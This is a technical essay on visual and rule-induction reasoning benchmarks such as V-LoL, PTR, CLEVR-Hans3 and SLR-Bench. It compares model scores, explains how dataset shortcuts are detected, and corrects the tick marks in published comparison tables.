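Inductive logic programming starts from the labels and looks for the program. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, state the condition for success precisely. Let *B* be the background knowledge, which here lists the cars in each train and their features. Let *E*<sup>+</sup> be the eastbound trains and *E*<sup>−</sup> the westbound ones. A proposed rule *H* solves the task if

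*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *E*<sup>+</sup> and *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *E*<sup>−</sup>

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In words, the facts and the rule together must imply that every eastbound train is eastbound, without implying this of any westbound train.

Whether V-LoL is an ILP problem depends partly on how researchers use it. In the V-LoL experiments, the two ILP programs, Aleph and Popper, produced explicit rules, while the neural classifiers only labelled images. ILP programs also need someone to decide which facts to extract from an image. As Helff and colleagues note, a train could be described by its cars, loads and axles, but also by its wheels, screws and reflections. A researcher who supplies only the first list tells the program which features might matter, and an image classifier doesn't get that help.

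SLR-Bench, a successor to V-LoL by Helff, Omar and colleagues, describes the trains in text and marks answers by the ILP condition itself. A program runs the model's rule on the trains in the prompt and accepts it if it separates eastbound from westbound. Suppose the hidden rule is "has a long car", but all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones happen to have a yellow car. SLR-Bench would accept "has a yellow car" as correct. In V-LoL's tests, the same answer would lose marks because it would misclassify many of the new trains. SLR-Bench avoids penalising a model for ambiguous examples, but it also accepts some rules that fit only by luck.

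### Relations, and PTR's scores by question type

All ten datasets in the V-LoL comparison have a tick under "Relation", so the column can't help anyone choose between them. It is more useful to ask which relations a dataset includes. Hong and colleagues define three kinds for PTR:

- Spatial relations hold between whole objects: left, right, in front and behind.
- Geometric relations hold between parts, such as a leg bar perpendicular to a door.
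- Same-attribute relations hold when two objects or parts match, for example when two tables have legs of the same colour.

The same word can mean different things in different datasets. In CLEVR, "behind" depends on the camera's viewpoint, while in Theory X a car is behind another if it is farther from the locomotive, wherever the camera is.

The table shows PTR's results for relation, analogy and arithmetic questions. The first score column comes from always giving the most common training answer for that question type. The second gives the highest score of any model that Hong and colleagues tested in 2021.

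| Question type | Most common answer | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 18.2% | 67.1% (NS-VQA) | 85.7% |
| Geometric relation | 41.7% | 67.1% (MDETR) | 76.4% |
| Same attribute | 39.5% | 62.5% (NS-VQA) | 94.2% |
| Spatial analogy | 32.9% | 68.7% (NS-VQA) | 84.2% |
| Geometric analogy | 26.7% | 34.3% (MDETR) | 73.7% |
| Comparing two counts | 51.7% | 75.3% (MAC(P)) | 83.3% |
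| Adding or subtracting counts | 19.8% | 43.4% (NS-VQA) | 75.6% |

The question types that people found easy were not always easy for the models. People did best on same-attribute questions, where the best model trailed them by almost 32 points. On geometric relations, which people found harder, the gap was only nine points.

### Arithmetic that is mostly counting

PTR's arithmetic questions involve two counts, each of one kind of part on one object. Some ask whether one count is equal to, greater than or less than the other. The rest ask for their sum or difference, which is always between 0 and 10. For example, a question might ask for the total number of legs on a chair and doors on a refrigerator.

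The sums are easy, so most of the difficulty probably lies in the counting. NS-VQA counted parts correctly 60.6% of the time. If its two counts in an arithmetic question were independent, it would get both right about 37% of the time (0.606²). Its actual score of 43.4% is slightly higher, as one would expect if two errors sometimes cancel out. The same calculation for people gives 69%, against an actual score of 75.6%. NS-VQA also gets a perfect arithmetic score when given true annotations, which suggests that counting is the problem.

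A model can miscount objects and still compare their numbers correctly. If an image shows four legs and two doors, a model that counts five legs will still answer correctly that there are more legs than doors. If the question requires adding or subtracting the counts, the same mistake gives a wrong answer unless a second mistake cancels it.

V-LoL's numerical rule, which requires some car's position to equal both its number of loads and its number of axles, also appears to require arithmetic. A car can be in positions one to four, have zero to three loads, and have two or three axles, which allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Only two satisfy the rule: a second car with two loads and two axles, and a third car with three loads and three axles. The third car must also be long, because a short car holds at most two loads.

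A model could therefore learn the numerical rule as two visual patterns, without comparing any numbers. Its score would look the same as that of a model that had understood the equality. Telling the two models apart would require cars with four or more axles, not just longer trains, and V-LoL's cars have at most three.

Helff and colleagues' neural classifiers scored far lower on this rule than on Theory X after training on 1,000 images. Helff and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can identify objects' attributes but struggle to reason about numbers. Another of their experiments suggests that the classifiers may have failed to read the loads and axles reliably, which could explain the low scores even if they can reason about numbers. In that experiment, networks trained directly to report each car's attributes gave unsatisfactory results with 1,000 images and much better ones with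 8,000.

The neuro-symbolic programs RCNN-Aleph and RCNN-Popper, which connect an image-reading network to Aleph and Popper, did much better on the numerical rule. Part of their advantage came from better perception, because their network had already been trained on 10,000 annotated images. The neural classifiers also improved substantially when trained on 10,000 images.

V-LoL's complex rule contains more comparisons, and some of them do little work. A train is eastbound if it meets at least one of these conditions:

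- A car's position is smaller than both its number of axles and its number of loads.
- A short car and a long car have the same colour, and the short car's position is smaller than the long car's number of axles.
- The train has cars of three different colours.

Every car has at least two axles, so the axle comparison in the first two conditions is always true when the car in question comes first. The first condition is then met by a first car with two or three loads, or a second car with three loads and three axles. If the short car is at the front, the second condition requires only matching colours. The third involves no arithmetic beyond counting colours. This rule was the hardest for all the methods, but its difficulty probably comes more from having three alternatives than from the calculations.

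### Three meanings of analogy

The "Analogy" column groups tasks that have little in common. In PTR, an analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to what?", as in the earlier question about a chair, a refrigerator and a table. The model must work out the relation between A and B, then find an object or part with the same relation to C. Similarly, in RAVEN the solver finds a change in one set of panels and applies it to another.

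Geometric analogies were the hardest question type in PTR for the models of 2021. In Hong and colleagues' table, NS-VQA scored 32.5% on them, below MDETR's 34.3% and not far above the 26.7% from always giving the most common answer. People scored 73.7%. Hong and colleagues write that NS-VQA did well on these questions while the other models failed, but that description would fit spatial analogies, where NS-VQA scored 68.7% and no other model reached 60%.

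In Bongard-LOGO, analogy means seeing one thing as another, such as treating a row of circles as the straight side of a trapezoid. According to Nie and colleagues, the solver must also know when not to do this. The solver does not have to transfer a relation from one pair of objects to another.

For V-LoL, Helff and colleagues describe analogical reasoning as finding a pattern shared by several cars, such as all yellow cars having the same load. None of their three rules has this form. The closest is the complex rule's condition about a short and a long car of the same colour, which PTR would classify as a same-attribute relation. A user could write a rule about yellow cars and their loads, but the published V-LoL scores don't measure performance on such a rule.

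A model's score on one dataset with a tick under "Analogy" is a poor predictor of its score on another. PTR's analogy questions and RAVEN suit readers interested in "A is to B as C is to what?", while Bongard-LOGO suits those interested in flexible perception.

### Newer models on the train problems

Helff and colleagues gave language models from 2023 written descriptions of 8 or 20 labelled trains and asked them to write a rule in Prolog. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 49% and 52% on new trains, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models do far better on similar problems.

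SLR-Bench has 20 levels of difficulty, with 50 test problems in each. In the five basic levels, every westbound train is a copy of an eastbound one except for the features that the rule mentions, so the difference is easy to spot. From the sixth level, the trains are random, and a language model writes 30% of the rules to add variety, including rules that use arithmetic and rules that refer to themselves. The rules also get longer and there are more trains. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and the table shows the percentage it solved.

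| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| o1 | 92 | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 97 | 71 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini, default | 99 | 82 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 99 | 83 | 63 | 38 |
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |

The basic levels no longer separate strong models, but the hard levels clearly did in 2025. Helff, Omar and colleagues write that no reasoning model succeeds on the hard levels, but this doesn't match their own results for o3 and GPT-5. Each column has 250 problems, so a score near 46% has a margin of error of about ±6 points, which is too wide to rank o3 and GPT-5. Newer models have probably raised the top score.

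The three rows for GPT-5 mini show that the amount of reasoning also matters. Its score on the hard problems rose from 7% at low effort to 38% at high effort, a much larger difference than the eight points between GPT-5 mini at high effort and GPT-5. Comparisons of models on this kind of task need to report how much reasoning each model was allowed.

SLR-Bench contains no images, so its scores measure the reasoning that V-LoL tests but not the perception. The text version of ACRE also tests reasoning without perception. On harder settings of the whole *REASONING GYM* library, o3-mini averaged 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3%. These averages cover more than 100 kinds of task, so they don't show how well any of the models handles ACRE's undetermined cases.

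### Newer models on rules in images

Tests with images give a less complete picture of the newest models. On Bongard's original puzzles, people solved 47 of 99 on average, and the five best averaged about 63. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 in an earlier study, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 44.

Langenfeld and colleagues raised Claude's score to 51 by adding programs. Their system has the model suggest twelve possible rules, then writes programs to test each rule on the images. To separate "elongated" from "compact" shapes, for example, a program can measure how close each shape is to a circle. The system tries several cut-off values and keeps the one that sorts the example images best, so the model doesn't have to guess one. If no program gets at least 90% of the examples right, the model judges the images directly.

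Programs helped most with spatial concepts and with judging whether shapes are the same. Claude's direct judgement was better for concepts that are hard to express in code. Some failures came earlier, when the model didn't propose the right rule. In one puzzle, the triangle is on the concave side of an arc. The models recognised triangles and concave shapes in other puzzles, but the system never proposed a rule that combined them.

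These puzzles were published in 1970, so a model may have seen their solutions in training. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of each puzzle and found almost no change in accuracy. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the model already had the rule in that test. Remembering the solutions would help when the model had to state the rule itself.

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* also combines a model with program search. The model lists the objects, properties and actions it detects in the examples, then describes each image in those terms. A search program tries combinations such as "birthday cake and candles" and keeps the one that best separates the positive examples from the counterexamples. In one case, a model used alone proposed "contains candles", although one of the counterexamples also had candles.

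Without the search, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, averaged 57.4% over five datasets and did no better than guessing on two of them, CLEVR-Hans3 and Bongard-RWR. With the search, its average rose to 70.9%. Since the same model described the images, much of its difficulty was probably in finding a rule that fit all the examples. Part of the gain may also come from having to describe every image in the same terms.

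*Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* compares visual puzzles with abstract questions like those in IQ tests. Models did much better on the visual puzzles, and the paper concludes that recognising visual patterns and discovering abstract rules are independent abilities. The gap alone doesn't establish that, because the abstract questions may just be more difficult. People also find some abstract tests, including MM-IQ, much harder. If the abilities were independent, a model's score on one kind of test would not help predict its score on the other.

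The strongest recent models get similar scores on at least one image test that requires inferring a rule, Ogata and colleagues' elimination problems, when the prompt lists the kinds of feature that could define a concept. Such a test is more likely to separate strong models if the prompt omits this list, or if the test's builder can make the rules harder, as in SLR-Bench.

Access to tools can also change what an inferred-rule test measures. *ReaComp* (2026) has a language model write one Python program that must solve SLR-Bench problems in general. The program receives the labelled trains and returns a rule. For the simplest problems, it needs to do little more than try every possible rule. Suppose a rule can specify one car's colour (five options), length (two), wall (two) and position (up to four), and can leave out any but not all of them. That gives at most 6 × 3 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 269 rules,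 which a computer can check almost instantly. A model that can run code may therefore score well by writing a good search program, while a model without code would have to find the rules by its own reasoning to get the same score.

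## Shortcuts that raise scores without reasoning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer. A book is the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include one, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. A model that always chooses the book gets 94% of the book questions right without using the image.

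Brown and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources, general knowledge and the statistics of a particular dataset. A model can estimate a refrigerator's height without seeing it, for example, because most refrigerators are about equally tall. A dataset's statistics can also make answers easy to guess. In VSI-Bench, which asks questions about videos of rooms, "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions.

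### Withholding the image

The easiest check is to score a baseline that doesn't use the image. Hong and colleagues report two for PTR. Choosing at random among the possible answers to each type of question scores 28.4%, and always giving the most common training answer scores 33.5%. NS-VQA scores 62.1%, which is 28.6 points above the better baseline. But on stability questions, NS-VQA scores 41.2% and the most common answer scores 43.5%, so NS-VQA's score there is no evidence that it learned anything about stability.

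The two baselines are close because Hong and colleagues used rejection sampling to even out how often each answer occurs. Their program counts the occurrences of each answer within a question type and discards a new question if the count for its answer exceeds the median count by more than a set margin. For example, if the median is 1,000 and the margin is 100, the program discards a new question with the answer "two" when more than 1,100 questions of that type already have that answer.

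Rejection sampling can limit common answers but not add rare ones, so the answers remain somewhat uneven. On geometric analogies, always giving the most common answer scores 26.7%, compared with 12.1% for random choice. The program also balances answers only within each question type, so an answer that is no more common than others across a type may still be the usual one for a particular wording. Neither baseline uses the wording, so a network trained on PTR's questions without the images might score above 33.5%.

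Current vision-language models, which take both images and text, can score well without the images by using general knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 18 widely used benchmarks without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% on 960 items without the image and between 57% and 94% with it. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the image.

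Yuan and colleagues removed every question that five models answered too well without the image. The cutoff was an average accuracy of 80% for yes/no questions and 50% for the rest, which eliminated 9,465 of 23,250 questions (40.7%). After two more filters removed questions that were too easy or had faulty answers, 27 models ranked almost exactly as they had on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.98). Shortcuts can therefore inflate scores without changing the broad order of models. The correlation is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because the 27 ranged from small open models to the strongest commercial ones.

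The number of questions that count as answerable without the image also depends on the rule used. For 2,190 of the 4,751 questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models was right without the image. Many of these could be lucky guesses, because more than half of the questions were multiple-choice or yes/no. If five models guess independently, at least one is right 76% of the time on a question with four options (1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>) and 97% of the time on a yes/no question. Averaging over models and repeated attempts, as Yuan and colleagues did, separates lucky guesses from real shortcuts much better.

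The way researchers withhold the image also affects scores on blind tests. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that models readily describe images they were never given. One model took first place on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any X-rays. Scores fell markedly when the prompt told models to guess because there was no image. A blind test that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how much of a normal score comes from the text.

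A model's answers can show where its blind score comes from. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of generated questions about structures of coloured blocks. When the researchers removed the images, all three models they tested answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors and scored 43%. On another type of question, all three always answered "0" and scored 51%. These scores only reflect how often "3" and "0" happened to be correct.

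### Training a model on the test questions

Testing a model without the image shows which questions it can already answer from the text, but not what it could learn from patterns in the dataset. Brown and colleagues therefore train a text-only model on the test set. They split the test questions into five parts, train the model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been scored. A large gain over the model's score before this training means answers in one part of the test help predict answers in another.

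| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions only | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The untrained model scored about 25 on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind test would not distinguish them. Training raised its score more than twice as much on VSI-Bench as on MMStar. Programs generate VSI-Bench's questions from templates, as they do for CLEVR and PTR, so a blind test after training would suit those datasets as well. Training on MMMU questions didn't help, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

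Models can learn such patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. Most of the gain was available without any video, so the 20.4-point rise alone is poor evidence that the model became much better at spatial reasoning.

The researchers then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. However, pruning also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because the mix of questions changed, scores on the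 pruned set are not comparable with scores on the original.

### Planting a misleading cue

Blind baselines are of little use for datasets such as V-LoL, where the only input is an image and half the trains go in each direction. Any shortcut must lie in the images. Researchers can test whether a model takes such shortcuts by planting one in the training images and removing it from the test images.

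Stammer and colleagues did this in CLEVR-Hans3, named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The dataset has three classes of CLEVR-style scenes:

| Class | What every scene contains | Misleading cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
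| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the training and validation images, the large cube in class 1 is always grey and the small sphere in class 2 is always metal. In the test images, the cube can be any colour and the sphere can be metal or rubber. An ordinary image classifier scored 99.55% on the validation images but 70.34% on the test images. Most of the drop came from the grey cube, while the metal sphere seems to have had very little effect.

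The low test score doesn't prove that the classifier reasoned badly, because "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits the training images of class 1 as well as the intended rule does, and nothing in those images shows that the colour is irrelevant. The test measures which of these two rules a model learns. It detects reliance only on the cues that the builders planted, so a model that passes may still rely on others.

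Stammer and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing information. First, they gave the classifier masks of the relevant objects and penalised it during training for attending to anything else. Heat maps then showed that it attended to the right objects, but its test score rose only to 70.77%. The mask marks the cube's pixels, which show both its shape and its colour, so a classifier can attend to the right object and still rely on the wrong property.

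Then they corrected a neuro-symbolic model, which first turns the image into a list of objects with their attributes and then classifies the list. Because colour and shape are separate entries in this list, a correction can apply to one and not the other. The researchers added this penalty to the training objective:

λ · (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*A*<sub>*id*</sub> − *e*<sub>*id*</sub>)²

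Here *N* is the number of images, *A*<sub>*id*</sub> is 1 if entry *d* matters for the class of image *i* and 0 otherwise, *e*<sub>*id*</sub> estimates how much that entry influenced the model's answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a class 1 scene, "large" and "cube" have *A* = 1 and "grey" has *A* = 0. If the estimated influence of "grey" is 0.8, that entry adds 0.64 to the sum, so training pushes the influence down.

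This correction raised the test score from 81.71% to 91.31%. The penalty used the true class rules, so the experiment shows that the model can follow a rule it is given, not that it can find the rule itself.

A person might notice that grey is misleading without knowing the full rules. Stammer and colleagues tested this case by telling the model that grey never matters. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, a gain more than five times its standard error over five training runs, but overall accuracy hardly changed. If the overall score is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The instruction was correct for those classes too, since grey is irrelevant to them, so the loss probably came from how the penalty affected training. Anyone who repairs a shortcut should therefore also check accuracy on the classes that didn't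 have one.

A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with misleading cues. The ordinary classifier did better on it, scoring 84.50% on the test images, and correcting its attention raised the score to 89.26%. Stammer and colleagues suggest that cues such as the grey cube are weaker here because large grey cubes appear more often in scenes of other classes. The same cue can therefore mislead a model much more in one dataset than in another, depending on what else is in the images.

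### Editing the image

A researcher with a generator can also change one feature of a test image and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. The test needs some edits that change the right answer and some that don't, because a model that never changes its answer would pass if every edit left the right answer the same.

Helff and colleagues made both kinds of edit to V-LoL's trains under Theory X, the rule about short, closed cars and barrels behind golden vases. One edit swapped the barrel and the vase, which turned westbound trains eastbound. The other removed all the roofs from eastbound trains that had a vase in front of a barrel, which left them eastbound. The table gives the percentage of trains that each model classified correctly. Aleph and Popper worked from true descriptions of the trains instead of images.

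| Model | Before swap | After swap | Before removing roofs | After removing roofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85.4 | 30.0 | 99.4 | 29.4 |
| EfficientNet | 84.1 | 45.9 | 99.7 | 49.4 |
| Vision Transformer | 79.4 | 49.5 | 98.9 | 51.1 |
| αILP | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Aleph | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Popper | 95.7 | 3.6 | 100 | 36.1 |

Scores after an edit mean little without the scores before it. A model that answered "eastbound" every time would get 100% after the swap, but 0% before it. The most informative number would be the share of trains that a model classified correctly both times. Helff and colleagues don't report this share, but given their averages, it must be between 15.4% (85.4 + 30.0 − 100) and 30.0% for ResNet on the swap.

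Popper's result shows that symbolic methods can take shortcuts too. If its answers had not changed after the swap, it would have scored 4.3%, close to its actual 3.6%. It probably ignored the two loads altogether, since a rule that required both in any order would have labelled the trains eastbound before the swap too.

The removed roofs were redundant but relevant to the class, although Helff and colleagues describe them as irrelevant. In the distribution that preserves the patterns of Michalski's trains, only short cars carry golden vases, so any closed car with a vase is a short, closed car, which is enough to make a train eastbound. Before the edit, the trains were eastbound both for this reason and because of the order of their loads, and afterwards only because of the order. A model that had learned only the first half of Theory X, the rule about short, closed cars, would score 100%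 before the edit and 0% after it. The large drops for the neural classifiers may come from learning half the rule, not from being distracted by an irrelevant detail.

Edits can also produce images unlike any in the training data. In Michalski's trains, some kinds of car always have a roof, so removing the roof creates a car that never appears in training. Part of the drop in scores may therefore resemble the failures on changed backgrounds. αILP and Aleph passed both tests, though only for Theory X.

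### Clues in the answer options

The options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. Suppose a puzzle generator makes each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one. The options might be three red triangles, two red triangles, three blue triangles and three red squares. A model can then pick "three red triangles" without looking at the puzzle, by choosing the most common number, color and shape.

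One way to detect such shortcuts is to remove the question and keep the options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a set of Polish questions about images, does this for its multiple-choice items, in addition to the usual test without images. The model still receives the image, so a score well above guessing means that the image or the options suggest the answer without the question. *Chimera* (2025) tests whether models rely on the wording of questions and options, and finds that Qwen models do so strongly, though the larger ones slightly less.

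The position of the right option can also be a clue. BedBench turned a block-counting question into a five-option multiple-choice question and deliberately put the right number third every time. Scores rose by 39 points on average compared with the open-ended version. Without the images, one model, Gemma4-31B, chose the third option every time and scored 100%. In BedBench's regular multiple-choice questions, the position of the right option varies, so always choosing the same position scores at most 37.3% on two of the tasks and 51.0% on the third.

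ACRE avoids clues of this kind because every question has the same three possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also made the four questions in each problem independent of one another, to limit statistical bias and the cheating possible in abstract reasoning tests. If one question followed from another, a model could compare the questions and ignore the example panels.

Fixed answers still allow guessing, so Zhang and colleagues also report how often a model gets all four questions in a problem right, which makes guessing much harder to mistake for reasoning. Always answering "lights up" scores 37.3% on single questions but only 1.87% on whole problems. The best purely neural network scored 43.6% and 3.5%, and the best method overall scored 66.3% and 27.0%.

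ACRE tests a shortcut method that treats an object as a cause if it appeared on a lit machine. The method correctly answered 99.3% of the questions that require comparing panels and 88.9% of those about objects tested directly. It scored 7.2% on objects that had failed to light the machine alone, and 1.7% on undetermined cases. A high score on only the first two question types is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

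### What V-LoL's documentation leaves open

V-LoL comes with a datasheet, which answers a standard list of questions about how a dataset was made and what it contains. Helff and colleagues answer "Yes" to the question of whether the dataset is free of biases. But they warn in their discussion of limitations that very complex rules can leave few possible scenes, so that the images contain unintended correlations. The "Yes" may refer to biases about people, which pictures of trains are unlikely to have. The images do contain shortcuts, since the neural classifiers' accuracy fell close to chance when the usual links between a car's features disappeared.

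Even V-LoL's numerical rule creates a possibly unintended correlation between a train's direction and its number of loads. Only a second car with two loads or a third car with three can satisfy the rule, so every eastbound train carries at least two loads, while a westbound train may carry none. A classifier that labels a train eastbound whenever it has two or more loads will beat guessing without comparing any car's position with its loads and axles.

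V-LoL stores a description of every train, so users who write a new rule can look for such patterns before training an image model. They could fit a simple classifier to totals such as the number of loads, colours or roofs, and change the rule or the mix of trains if the classifier scores well above 50%. Brown and colleagues do something similar with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. They use features such as the average size of each kind of object.

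## Reading and correcting a comparison table

The comparison tables in Helff and colleagues' V-LoL paper and Hong and colleagues' PTR paper share four datasets and five headings, so a reader can check them against each other as well as against the papers on each dataset.

### The two tables

Helff and colleagues give these marks to VQA and the four reference datasets:

| Heading | VQA | CLEVR | RAVEN | PTR | Kandinsky |
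|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Compositional objects | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Rich scene information | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Variable number of test objects | ✗ | (✓) | ✗ | ✗ | (✓) |
| Diagnostic | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Programmable logic | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Relation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Arithmetic | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Analogy | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| ILP | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

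Hong and colleagues do not include Kandinsky Patterns, and they use eight headings:

| Heading | VQA | CLEVR | RAVEN | PTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Objects | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Parts | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Diagnostic | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Geometry | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Analogy | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Physics | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

Each table includes only headings under which its new dataset has a tick. PTR has a tick under all eight headings in its own table, but under only seven of the ten in the V-LoL table. In the V-LoL table, Helff and colleagues leave out "Geometry" and "Physics", which V-LoL's published rules don't involve, and add "Programmable logic" and "ILP", where only V-LoL has a tick.

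The number of ticks in a row depends on who chose the headings, so it doesn't measure quality. This doesn't mean that either group chose headings just to look good. People usually build a dataset to supply something that earlier ones lack, and a table is a quick way to show it. Hong and colleagues left arithmetic out of their headings, although PTR has a category of arithmetic questions.

Some headings also don't help a reader choose between datasets. Hong and colleagues' "Objects", like "Relation", has a tick for every dataset. "Programmable logic" and "ILP" distinguish V-LoL from the nine older datasets but not those nine from one another.

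With so few useful headings, very different datasets can look almost the same. In the V-LoL table, CURI and Kandinsky Patterns differ only under "3D". But CURI comes with 14,929 rules and a fixed set of test episodes, while researchers can write their own rules for Kandinsky Patterns, which have no standard test. CLEVR and CLEVR-Hans3 differ only under "Diagnostic", although models answer questions in CLEVR and sort images into three classes in CLEVR-Hans3.

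### Where the tables agree

If "Parts" and "Compositional objects" count as the same heading, the two tables share four datasets and five headings, which gives 20 pairs of marks. The tables agree on 19 of them. For example, both describe RAVEN as flat, made of parts and based on analogy. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent checks would be, because Helff and colleagues cite the PTR paper and may have worked from its table.

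Matching marks can also be wrong. Both tables give VQA a tick under "3D", which is correct for its photographs but not for its 50,000 clip-art scenes.

The one disagreement is also about VQA, which is marked as having "Compositional objects" in one table and as lacking "Parts" in the other. Both marks are defensible. Helff and colleagues define compositional objects as objects that consist of other objects, and photographs contain many of them, such as bicycles with wheels. Hong and colleagues write that VQA, CLEVR and two similar datasets lack dense annotations and questions about parts. VQA's photographs show parts, but nobody has labelled them systematically. Someone who wants to train a model to find parts needs to know whether the parts are labelled, and the heading "Compositional objects" doesn't indicate that.

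Tables like these are still useful for a first selection. The V-LoL table, for example, correctly shows that only PTR and V-LoL combine rendered scenes, objects with parts and detailed annotations, so someone who needs all three doesn't need to read eight other papers.

### Arithmetic under two definitions

The "Arithmetic" marks are the hardest to defend. Helff and colleagues count comparisons such as "less than" and "equal to" as arithmetic reasoning, and their example is working out whether one car has fewer loads than another. Yet they mark CURI as lacking arithmetic, even though Vedantam and colleagues gave its rule language a counting function and symbols for "equal to", "greater than" and "less than", and made a separate test of counting.

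CLEVR has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues include questions such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?", which require counting two groups and comparing the totals. A later survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), lists number comparison among the skills that CLEVR can test separately. For Kandinsky Patterns, Müller and Holzinger give the example statement that a figure "contains 4 red triangles and more yellow objects than circles".

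A stricter definition that required adding or subtracting would explain the crosses, but it would also remove V-LoL's own tick, since its three published rules involve only counting and comparing.

| Dataset | Published mark | Compares counts | Adds or subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | ✗ | Yes | No |
| CURI | ✗ | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky Patterns | ✗ | Yes, in an example statement | No published example |
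| PTR | ✓ | Yes | Yes |
| V-LoL | ✓ | Yes, in two of its three rules | No |

Neither definition gives the published marks. The broad one adds three ticks, and the strict one takes V-LoL's away.

Whether V-LoL's tick is accurate also depends on the rule. In a separate table, Helff and colleagues list the skills each rule requires, and they mark Theory X as needing neither counting nor arithmetic. They used Theory X to test models on new backgrounds and edited trains, so those tests don't measure arithmetic.

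### Other marks in doubt

**Programmable logic.** Kandinsky Patterns and CURI each have a cross under this heading, but both have rules that can be programmed. Müller and Holzinger let the rule behind a Kandinsky Pattern be any function that returns 1 for figures that belong and 0 for the rest, and CURI's rules are short formal expressions that a computer can evaluate on any scene. V-LoL's generator is more convenient, but if the heading refers to that convenience, the heading should name it.

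The table gives Bongard-LOGO a cross for inductive logic programming (ILP), but Helff and colleagues later name it in the same paper as an example of a popular ILP benchmark. The cross is easier to defend than the later description, since Bongard-LOGO gives the solver images and no written background knowledge. However, V-LoL's neural classifiers don't get written background knowledge either.

For **compositional objects**, RAVEN has a tick and Kandinsky Patterns has a cross. Hong and colleagues describe RAVEN's images as mainly simple 2D shapes in a hierarchical representation. If arranging simple shapes into larger structures is enough for a tick, Kandinsky Patterns should have one too, because one of its challenges has small shapes that form a big one.

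Neither paper defines the heading **Diagnostic** in its table. CLEVR has a tick, presumably because its question programs show which skills each question requires. CURI has a cross, although each of its splits tests a particular kind of generalisation. It also supplies every scene as both an image and a written description, so researchers can test reasoning without perception. CLEVR-Hans3 has a cross too, although its builders included misleading cues to test whether a model relies on them.

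**Variable number of test objects.** The ticks in brackets probably mean that users could generate larger test scenes themselves. The datasets with bracketed ticks include those by Johnson and colleagues, Müller and Holzinger, and Vedantam and colleagues, who all offer code for making new items. PTR has a cross, and Hong and colleagues announce the release of the dataset and the models they tested, but not of a generator. Readers shouldn't have to infer what the brackets mean.

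### What a correct tick can hide

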